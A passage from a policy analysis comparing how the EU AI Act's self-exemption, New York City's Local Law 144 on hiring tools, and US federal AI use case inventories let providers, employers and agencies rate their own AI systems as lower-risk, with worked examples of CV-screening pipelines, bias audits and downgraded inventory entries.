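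The recruiter's involvement in step 6 doesn't lower the rating of the earlier steps. The European Commission rules out exempting a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Condition (b) doesn't exempt them either, because the recruiter acts after the software. An employer could instead have her choose first and use the software to check her finished shortlist. That might well be safer, since she would form her own view before seeing any advice, and Wilson and colleagues found that biased advice sways people's choices. But to point out a strong applicant she has passed over, the software must evaluate the applicants. It would therefore be profiling them, so reversing the order would not lower the rating.

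### Split systems and linked agents

Three of the five automated steps could leave the high-risk tier if each were rated alone. A vendor that had built the whole pipeline might be tempted to sell it as five small products. A change in how a system is described or divided is a reclassification if it moves the system to another tier, and that reclassification is gaming if the risk stays the same.

The European Commission wrote paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 of its draft partly to prevent this. Under paragraph 75, split modules count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. Steps 1 to 5 together produce a ranked list of applicants, so the whole pipeline is high-risk, including the converter. Similarly, if one AI agent collects applications, another extracts qualifications and a third scores them, the agents form one system as long as they jointly serve the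 high-risk purpose.

For a single vendor, this improves on rating the steps alone. Chen and Xiao's experiment showed that a layout like that of a badly converted file can change a model's decisions. A vendor that has to manage the risks of the entire pipeline has a legal reason to test for this effect.

Under paragraph 76, procedural and preparatory functions connected to a high-risk system can stay exempt if they are "genuinely separable" from it and do not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. The Commission does not define "genuinely separable", and the rest of the sentence can be read in two ways.

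On a broad reading, every step before the scoring model loses the exemption. The model's only input is the records from step 3, step 3's only input is the text from step 1, and the score affects who gets an interview. This reading is simple, but it greatly narrows recital 53. The recital's own example of a harmless task is turning unstructured data into structured data, which would stop being exempt whenever a scoring model used the result. The exemption would apply mainly where a person reads the output.

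On a narrower reading, only the function's own output counts. The converter stays exempt because plain text, unlike a score, does not influence the recruiter's assessment. This is plausible as long as the converter works, but a faulty conversion can change the decision. Neither Article 6(3) nor the draft settles whether a provider must consider the influence of such errors. Since Annex III generally classifies systems by intended purpose, normal operation seems the more likely legal standard. It is a poor standard for finding harm, because almost all of a converter's influence on hiring comes from its mistakes.

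"Separable" could have an engineering or a commercial meaning. An engineer might call the converter separable because the employer can replace it with another vendor's without changing the scoring model. A lawyer might ask whether it has its own name, price and contract, which any vendor can arrange. Carmakers face a stricter rule (see the section on driver assistance). They may split a safety requirement between components only if the components are sufficiently independent. The Commission's draft does not require evidence of independence. If it did, step 1 would have trouble passing, because its errors go straight into the input of step 3.

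A clearer case is an agent that sends invitations after the recruiter has chosen whom to interview. It acts after the decision and passes nothing back, so paragraph 76 should protect it. But paragraph 90 withdraws the exemption from any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning what the connected systems do. Taken literally, this would exclude the scheduling agent as soon as it exchanged messages with the scoring agent. Paragraph 75 is narrower because it requires the linked parts to serve a high-risk purpose together. The wording of paragraph 90 may be unfinished, since it refers readers to paragraph 72 for an explanation, but paragraph 72 covers a different subject, the assessment of natural persons.

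The rule is hardest to apply when the parts come from different companies. In its July 2026 statement on the draft, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK), the umbrella body of 79 regional chambers, noted that agents from several vendors increasingly work alongside open-source components and rule-based tools. It predicted that businesses would struggle to draw the boundaries of a system and divide responsibility for it. In the CV example, the converter's maker may not know that a scoring model uses its output, and the scoring vendor may not know which converter the employer has bought. Only the employer sees the combination, and it may be the least able of the three to write technical documentation. Paragraph 75 makes the combination one system but does not identify its provider.

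### Who decides, and what a wrong answer costs

The provider decides whether its own system is exempt. Before launch, it must write down the system's purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition for exemption applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. No authority has to approve this assessment. The provider keeps it, hands it over if a national authority asks, and enters the system in an EU database. The European Commission encourages companies and agencies that buy AI to look up the entry.

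National market surveillance authorities can review a provider's claim that its system is exempt. Under *Article 80* in the European Commission's online edition, an authority with sufficient reason to think that an exempted system is high-risk must evaluate it against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, which gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the Act and may set a deadline.

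Under Article 80, a provider is subject to fines if it fails to bring the system into compliance in time, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements. A provider that makes an honest mistake and corrects it promptly is not subject to fines under this article. Intent will be difficult to prove while the exemption's conditions are this vague, because a provider can point to a plausible memo explaining why it thought the task was preparatory.

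Article 80 refers to Article 99 for the size of the fines but doesn't specify which of several maximums applies. The most likely is the one for breaches of a provider's main duties, which is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act's penalty rules. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and in July 2026 the European Union extended that concession to somewhat larger firms.

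A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Take a firm with a turnover of €10 million, whose largest possible fine F is 3% of that, or €300,000. Let C be the cost of complying with the high-risk rules, which the 2021 study for the Commission put at €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a firm of 50 people. A firm that games the exemption and gets caught pays the fine and then has to comply anyway. If p is the probability of getting caught, gaming costs p × (F + C) on average, and it is cheaper than complying when

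p < C / (F + C).

With C at €216,000, the threshold is 216 / 516, or about 42%. With C at €319,000, it is 319 / 619, or about 52%. Authorities would therefore have to catch roughly half of such firms and impose the maximum fine each time to make gaming unprofitable. For a company with a turnover of €500 million and the same compliance costs, F is €15 million and the threshold falls to between 1.4% and 2.1%. The calculation leaves out lost customers and damage to a firm's reputation, which may deter more than the fine does. Still, the fines give large companies a much stronger reason to classify honestly than they give small ones.

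### What is left of the registration duty

An authority needs a reason to open an evaluation, and the database is one place to find it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the duty to register exempted systems, as part of the package that became the July 2026 amendment. The EU kept the duty in the adopted law, and Recital 22 calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers must also still document their assessments.

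The entry is now shorter. *Annex VIII* in the European Commission's online edition still requires providers to give their name and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition they rely on, and whether the system is on the market. The amendment deleted a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. Both items appear in an earlier version of the list, in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

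An entry for the software in step 3 might therefore contain little more than "extracts information from CVs" and "condition (a)". A reader would learn that the vendor considers extraction a narrow procedural task, but not whether the software also rates people's skills. National authorities can demand the full assessment to find out, but the Act gives rejected applicants and journalists no such right. Because the entry doesn't list countries, even an inspector in Lisbon can't tell from it whether the product is available in Portugal. Deleting the summary saves providers very little, because they still have to write out their reasons in the internal assessment.

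Registration also depends on how a vendor describes its product. A "CV parser for recruiters" may well fall under Annex III, in which case its vendor has to document the exemption and register. If a rival sold the same software as a document parser for offices and excluded hiring in all its materials, its product might fall outside Annex III and not need to be registered. The database would then list only the vendor that was more candid about how its software could be used.

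If the database holds little information, the exemption could be harder to correct later. The Commission may add or loosen conditions if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, and it must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Neither change may reduce the overall level of protection. Much of the evidence for deleting a condition would have to come from the database and the authorities' checks, and the summaries of providers' reasons would have been the easiest part of that evidence to study.

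### The dispute over self-exemption

In September 2023, while the Act was being negotiated, more than a hundred civil society organisations, including the network European Digital Rights, asked legislators to remove the exemption. They called it a loophole because companies that benefit from a low rating would assign that rating themselves. They also expected countries to interpret the exemption differently and authorities to lack the staff to check the ratings. The final Act has safeguards relevant to these concerns, such as the closed list of conditions, the exclusion of systems that profile people, and the database. But the provider still decides first whether the exemption applies, and its decision may often be the only one.

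The DIHK, a business group, warns that a high-risk label may discourage businesses from deploying a system. It thinks Article 6 may add to this reluctance because it presumes a listed system to be high-risk and only then lets the provider argue for an exemption. The DIHK also calls the term "material influence" vague, and fears that a finding of profiling could make every AI system in a linked group high-risk, including agents that only transfer information or handle documents.

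The DIHK is right about the vagueness, as the CV summary and database search cases show, but its proposed remedy goes too far. It wants companies that document their systems openly and in good faith to be able to rely on their own assessment, with sanctions only for deliberate misrepresentation. Article 80 already comes close to this on fines. But if an honest assessment were binding even when it was wrong, a vendor that sincerely misread the law could keep selling a scoring tool without any of the high-risk safeguards, leaving applicants as unprotected as if the vendor had misrepresented the tool deliberately.

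The DIHK also argues that tools under meaningful human oversight should generally stay out of the high-risk tier. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues counts against this, at least for tools that give advice about individual applicants. The argument is stronger for agents that only move documents.

The two sides agree on much about hiring. The DIHK lists CV screening, candidate ranking, profile matching and automated pre-selection among the uses that may deserve the high-risk label, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as a standard example of a high-risk use. The DIHK wants to keep language assistants for job advertisements out of the tier, and there is little reason to dispute this, since polishing a text that a person has written fits condition (b). The two sides mainly disagree about the steps that feed a score and about some uses outside recruitment. For example,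 the DIHK would exempt software that recognises emotions in call centres if the operator uses only aggregated statistics. That is hard to reconcile with the bar on profiling, because the software probably has to assess each speaker before anyone can aggregate the results.

The Commission may soon answer some of these questions in its guidelines on high-risk classification. The Act required it to publish them by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared only on 19 May, as the law firm PLMJ noted in *Classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 July, a month later than planned. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In September the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described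 them as a draft, and the Commission appears not to have published a final version by early December.

So far, nobody has shown that a provider has gamed the exemption. Authorities have had the power to re-evaluate systems since 2 August 2026, the start date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 80*. But the classification rules do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, so no provider needs an exemption yet. Warnings about a loophole, or about harmless agents ending up in the high tier, are predictions. Those who expect gaming can point to the incentives, since the provider describes the task, picks the condition, keeps its reasons out of public view and avoids a large bill. The closest evidence from practice concerns honest mistakes. Schnitzer and colleagues saw engineers go wrong on easier questions than whether a function is separable.

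Better evidence will take time, because systems already on sale in December 2027 stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Once the database has enough entries, researchers could compare them with vendors' sales pages. If a vendor registered its parser as a narrow procedural tool but advertised it as a way to find the best candidates, that would be strong evidence of gaming the exemption. The same is true if a scoring product left the high-risk tier after its vendor renamed the scores without changing the software. A large number of exemptions would be much weaker evidence, since many products really do only convert files.

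## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. Whether a piece of software is such a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output. Employers have had to make that judgement themselves since July 2023, and nobody has to approve it. There is therefore already some evidence of how a test based on influence works. There is none yet from the EU's exemption, which also depends on influence.

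### When a tool falls under the law

The law covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, if an employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. Read broadly, those words cover almost any scoring tool, since few employers would buy a score that gave them no substantial help. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed them in its final rules. A tool now counts only if the employer does at least one of the following:

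- relies solely on the output and considers nothing else;
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that rests on other factors, including a person's decision.

The law does not cover some functions, however much they matter. Under the rules, converting a CV from PDF or transcribing an interview does not produce a simplified output, so the file converter in the CV example needs no audit even if its errors change the scores. To be covered, software must also use a technique in which a computer at least partly works out which inputs matter and how much. A filter that a manager writes by hand is therefore not covered, even if it rejects people automatically.

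Whether the law applies also depends on the stage of hiring. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of official answers to common questions, explains that the law covers screening at any point in the process, not just the final choice. But the law counts only people who have applied for a specific position as job candidates, so an employer needs no audit or notice to run the same software over a database of CVs and decide whom to invite to apply.

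### Two employers with the same tool

Suppose two employers in the city buy the same scoring tool. Each combines the tool's score with a recruiter's rating of the CV and a rating for experience, all out of 100, and interviews the applicants with the highest totals. The employers differ only in how they weight the three scores.

| | Weight at employer A | Weight at employer B | Applicant 1 | Applicant 2 |
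|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's score | 40% | 30% | 90 | 40 |
| Recruiter's rating | 30% | 35% | 70 | 75 |
| Experience | 30% | 35% | 60 | 65 |
| Total at employer A | | | 75 | 58 |
| Total at employer B | | | 72.5 | 61 |

Employer A gives the tool more weight than any other criterion, so it needs an audit. Employer B gives the tool the least weight, so it doesn't need one. But both employers prefer applicant 1, even though the recruiter's and experience ratings favour applicant 2. The applicants differ by 50 points on the tool's score and by only 5 on each of the other criteria. At employer B, the tool's score puts applicant 1 ahead by 15 points, and the other two criteria together reduce that lead by 3.5.

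The weight in a formula is therefore a poor measure of influence, and the rules contain no better one. Many recruiters don't use a formula. Someone who glances at a score and then reads the CV would struggle to say how much weight she gave the score. An inspector might argue that employer B's score overruled the other criteria, but that would be hard to prove, because the recruiter supplied a number and never reached a conclusion of her own for the score to overrule.

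Splitting the score makes the law even easier to avoid. If the vendor replaces the single score with separate scores for skills, experience and fit, employer B can weight each at 20% and the recruiter's rating at 40%. The tool would then supply 60% of the total, but under a literal reading of the rules the law would not cover it, because no single output outweighs the recruiter's rating.

Ranked lists cause a different problem. If 1,000 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, the employer can truthfully say that a person chose everyone it interviewed. But it rejected the other 950 because of their ranking, which looks very much like relying solely on the tool. The EU's AI Act avoids these problems because it treats software that scores applicants as high-risk, whatever weight the employer gives the score.

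### The bias audit

An auditor starts with the selection rate, which is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose that 50 men apply and 20 move forward, a rate of 40%, while 12 of 40 women do, a rate of 30%. The impact ratio for women is

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. In a small sample, one person can change the ratio noticeably. If one more woman had moved forward, it would have been 0.81.

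For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates this by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them, which can reveal differences that don't appear in the broader groups. In a worked example in the city's rules, the impact ratio is 0.82 for women overall but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men.

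Local Law 144 does not prohibit an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.33. DCWP explains that the law requires an audit but no particular response to the results, although federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

The audit also misses many failures. If a tool misreads CVs with two columns, and men and women use that layout equally often, the impact ratio for women may stay close to 1 while the tool rejects good applicants of both sexes. The required categories also leave out age. Wright and colleagues note in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the first US case of algorithmic hiring bias, settled in 2023, concerned software that rejected all older applicants. An audit that met New York's minimum would not have measured the effect on them. If someone had typed an age limit into the software, the software might not have counted as a covered tool.

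Whether the law covers a tool also depends on how the individual employer uses it, but an auditor may pool data from several employers, and an employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' data. If that employer then interviews the top 5% of applicants but the others interviewed the top half, the published ratio may be a poor guide to its own hiring.

### What employers published

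In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the documents the law requires. The sample was 391 employers, drawn at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

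Only 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit report, and 13 had published a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit report and 12 had published a notice.

These numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- the employer doesn't use an automated tool;
- it uses one but doesn't know about the law;
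- it has decided that its tool is outside the law;
- it is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one;
- it has had an audit but is keeping the results to itself;
- it sends its notices by email or post;
- it has published the documents where they are hard to find.

Some of these cases are lawful. An employer may email its notice to applicants, and the students couldn't have seen such a notice because they didn't apply for any jobs. A missing audit summary is slightly more suspicious, since employers that use a covered tool must post one online, but an employer with no covered tool has nothing to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

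The rate of compliance with the duty to publish an audit depends on how many employers use a covered tool, which is unknown. With 14 published audits, the rate would be 70% if 20 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used one, and 7% if 200 did. Both rates assume that the law required all 14 audits, but one employer in the study published its audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

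### The state's audit of enforcement

DCWP can demand information that students can't, but it seems to have made little use of this power. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general hotline, never reached DCWP. DCWP had also found only one problem in its review of 32 companies' published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

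The gap between 1 and 17 concerns only employers that had published an audit. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The potential problems included weak methods and doubts about auditors' independence. The figures show that DCWP checked audits poorly, but they don't show how many employers had wrongly decided that they didn't need one.

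DCWP had an arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. The department also received very few complaints, which would be expected even if many employers were breaking the law, because applicants can't see how much weight an employer gave to a score.

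Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and had rarely used it.

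DCWP may soon become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who built a reputation for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now.

### Why so few employers published audits

Employers have reasons to avoid the law. A published ratio below 0.8 could help an applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The fine for not publishing the ratio is at most $1,500 per violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

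The published ratios also look too good. Only nine of the 386 in the study were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Groves and colleagues interviewed people in the auditing industry for a companion study, some of whom thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violated that rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This is good evidence of concealment, but not of employers misclassifying their tools, since those clients knew they needed an audit.

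The evidence on classification comes mainly from employers' replies to the researchers. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some employers' websites also told applicants that the company did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt an employer, because the law also applies when a tool's score is given the most weight, so these employers had either misunderstood the rules or hoped that readers would misunderstand them.

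It is also plausible that many employers without audits are outside the law, because its rules are so narrow. Read correctly, the law does not cover an employer that gives the score and the recruiter's rating equal weight, or one that uses AI only to schedule interviews. Wright and colleagues found no vendor offering to replace human judgement in hiring completely. One company told them that it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. A rule based on influence is supposed to encourage employers to rely less on automated scores, so some of the missing audits may be a sign that the law is having its intended effect.

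Employers' decisions that the law did not cover them probably explain more of the missing audits than concealment does. It is unknown how many of those decisions were wrong, because 26 replies from 391 employers are too few for a reliable estimate and firms deliberately evading the law had little reason to answer. Weak enforcement fits either explanation, because it did little to deter evasion or correct honest mistakes.

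DCWP could find out much more from hiring records. If an employer uses a formula, an inspector could recalculate the totals without the tool's score and count how many people on the shortlist change. If recruiters use their own judgement, the employer could hide the score from some of them and compare their choices with the other recruiters' choices. In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would show what a tool produces, but not how much a recruiter relies on it.

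### Other ways to draw the line

Colorado's legislature has tried two versions of an influence test. Its 2024 AI act regulated systems that served as a "substantial factor" in important decisions about jobs, housing and other services (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). That act will never take effect, because the governor signed a replacement with lighter duties on 14 May 2026, weeks before the old act was due to start. The new act applies from 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and covers technology used to "materially influence" such a decision. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Employer B's tool would very probably qualify, despite its 30% weight. The trade association CCIA (2026) considers the threshold too low.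 It wants the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools are outside the law when a human keeps full authority over the decision, which could exempt a recruiter who asks an ordinary chatbot to score CVs. In August the Colorado Attorney General's Office asked the public for comments on the test in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). US federal agencies must similarly decide whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision, as the next section explains.

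Wright and colleagues suggest dropping the question of influence and covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers A and B would then both need an audit, and neither could avoid one by adjusting its weights. An employer would also have less reason to reduce its reliance on a doubtful score, because it would need the audit anyway, but that drawback seems acceptable for a duty as limited as New York's. The rules already let employers that use the same tool share an audit if they contribute their own data, so complying might cost employer B fairly little. Its applicants would at least learn that software had scored them.

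## High-impact AI in the US federal government's inventories

US federal agencies rate the risk of their own AI uses, and they have to publish a list of those uses with the rating for most of them. These lists, called AI use case inventories, began with a 2020 executive order, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. They show which uses an agency first considered risky and then rated low. Providers in the EU will keep most of that reasoning in their own files, and in New York City an outsider can't tell which employers have decided that the hiring law doesn't cover them.

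The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency management, sets the rules for the inventories. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI advances an agency's mission or supports its decisions. For 20 routine kinds of use, such as drafting documents or summarising meetings, agencies may report uses collectively unless a particular use is high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to submit inventories.

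### Two memos and one test

The Biden administration's OMB memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, created two labels for AI. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on their rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect safety.

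The Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of Artificial Intelligence through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which merges the two labels into one, "high-impact". AI is now high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on rights, access to programmes, health, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. Neither memo defines "principal basis".

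Both memos list purposes that agencies must presume to be risky. The 2025 list has 15 categories, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs. It no longer names eligibility for student aid or decisions about protecting children. Under the 2024 memo, the presumption applied where AI could "control or significantly influence" outcomes, and the final test was whether AI was "a principal basis" for them. The 2025 memo narrowed the presumption to listed purposes where AI serves as a principal basis. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the change as a move from "control or significantly influence" to "the principal basis", which is true of the presumption but not of the final test. Read literally, the new presumption is circular, because an agency would have to apply the final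 test to find out whether the presumption applied. In practice, agencies treat any use on the list as presumed high-impact.

An agency must test high-impact AI and write an impact assessment before deploying it. Someone outside the development team reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the AI, train its operators, keep a human responsible, and offer appeals and a way to give feedback. M-24-10 also required agencies to tell people when rights-impacting AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them choose a human instead. M-25-21 requires neither. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI.

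### How an agency rates a presumed use as not high-impact

Under the 2025 memo, the decision runs as follows:

1. Staff compare the use with the 15 categories. A use outside them can still meet the definition of high-impact, but nobody has to explain in writing why it doesn't.
2. For a listed use, they ask whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect. Human oversight does not settle the question, but OMB notes that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis.
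3. If they conclude that it isn't, "an appropriate agency official" documents this and notifies the agency's Chief AI Officer, who may overrule the decision at any time.
4. The Chief AI Officer gives the document to OMB if OMB asks for it. The agency must publish a summary of the decision and its justification.

Under the 2024 memo, only the Chief AI Officer could make this decision, and had to base it on a risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer also had to send OMB the reasons and evidence within 30 days. A more junior official can now sign, and OMB no longer receives the evidence automatically.

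An agency can instead ask for a waiver, which leaves the rating alone but removes some of the duties.

| | Determination | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Becomes "not high-impact" | Stays "high-impact" |
| Who decides | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
| What the agency must show | The use doesn't meet the definition | A required practice would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations |
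| Duties removed | All the minimum practices | Only the practices named in the waiver |
| Report to OMB | On request | Within 30 days |
| Later review | When the Chief AI Officer chooses | Every year |

A determination takes less work than a waiver and removes more duties, so an agency that could plausibly justify either has good reason to prefer it. Waivers do seem to be rare. The government-technology news site FedScoop identified the Energy Department as one of the only agencies using one (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The waiver exempts a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department rates the tool as not high-impact and tools with that rating don't need a waiver.

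Pilots are also exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies them.

### The counts for 2024 and 2025

| | 2024 inventory | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | About 2,130 | 3,611 |
| Rights- or safety-impacting (2024), high-impact (2025) | 351 (16.5%) | 445 (12.3%) |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not to be | No such category | 110 (3.0%) |

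The 2025 total comes from Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The counts of higher-risk uses come from Brookings, whose percentages imply the 2024 total. Government Executive gives a lower 2024 total of 1,757, probably from the first consolidated list, published in December 2024. That list lacked the Departments of Transportation and Education, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024).

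The figure of 110 is from FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The published data include this category. The *Glossary* of an independent website for browsing the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) inventory lists it as one of three possible ratings, along with a field for the justification. OMB's list of inventory fields doesn't include one for a justification, which may help explain why some agencies give one and others don't.

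The share of uses in the top category fell by 4.2 percentage points, but this doesn't mean that agencies became that much more lenient. NASA listed 425 uses in 2025, up from 18, mainly because it began to include research projects, and it now rates one as high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be

444 / 3,186 ≈ 13.9%,

so NASA accounts for about 1.6 points of the fall. If the 110 uses that agencies argued down had kept the high-impact label, the share for the whole government would have been 15.4%. The 2024 figure also leaves out any uses that agencies had argued down that year, so even this comparison is rough.

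Following individual uses gives better evidence. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name. Of those labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their higher rating. Eight other uses gained a higher rating. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, among them software that helps FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

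Agencies also differ widely in the share of their AI uses they rate as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* gives shares of 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Department of Justice and 23% at the Department of Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rated two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact and argued that 13 others should not be rated that way. Differences in the agencies' work explain some of this variation, but HHS works in health care and child welfare, where a low share is harder to explain than at NASA.

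### Entries that lost their high rating

Three HHS entries lost their higher ratings in different ways. One is a Palantir tool used by the Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for unaccompanied migrant children. The tool helps the office process notices about children separated from their parents. Border officials send the details as free text, and the tool extracts them and checks that none are missing. HHS rated the tool safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, HHS presumed it was high-impact but determined that it was not, because it is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices" and its output is not a principal basis for a decision.

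The tool appears to be the same, and the part of the definition that HHS relied on is unchanged, but HHS changed its judgement of how much the output matters. Its reasoning resembles the EU's exemption for turning unstructured data into structured data, and has the same weakness as a low rating for the CV converter. If the tool wrongly marks a notice as complete, staff may never ask for the missing information about a child's parents.

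The second entry concerns reports about the safety of children who have left the office's care. In 2024 HHS called the use "Triaging Notice of Concern Submissions" and stated that the AI would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar 2025 entry, "Structuring Notice of Concern Data", mentions extracting data and checking completeness but not priorities. A lower rating may be fair if HHS removed the recommendations from the system, but it is gaming if HHS removed them only from the description. FedScoop could not establish whether the two entries describe the same system, and HHS did not answer its questions. A permanent identifier would help readers match the entries, but OMB lets agencies delete the identifier column from their public inventories.

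The third entry, "Scholarship Insight", is a planned tool that would read essays from applicants for health-service scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". It had one of the two higher-risk labels in 2024. In 2025 HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact. The change in the rules may matter here, because the new list no longer names student aid. But the definition still covers access to education, and a first score could easily decide which applicants a human considers seriously. This is the hardest of the three downgrades to defend, given what the tool is supposed to do.

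DHS changed several ratings when it updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection moved "Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity" from high-impact to presumed but not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that when DHS lowers a rating, "the file gets thinner". OMB's reporting form requires the safeguard answers only for deployed high-impact uses, so they are likely to disappear just when an outsider would want to check whether the lower rating was right.

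DHS did give a reason for downgrading the "Consular Consolidated Database", which immigration officers use to screen visa applications and which uses facial recognition to detect fraud. It said the tool is an advanced search function whose outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. That is plausible when a match leads an officer to examine the file, but much less so when the search misses a match, because the officer may have no other reason to look. OMB counts AI that "merely informs" a decision as a source of risk, but its test for the high-impact label leaves out much of that risk.

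Other changes look like corrections. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two general office assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. The original label was probably too high unless staff were using them for decisions about people or safety. DHS also raised the rating of an airport screening tool called "Answer Engine". A more questionable change was moving a use back to an earlier stage. Immigration and Customs Enforcement relabelled its licence-plate tool as a pilot, although DHS had reported that it became operational in September 2025. The change could exempt the tool from the minimum practices without any argument about its risk.

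### What the inventories leave out

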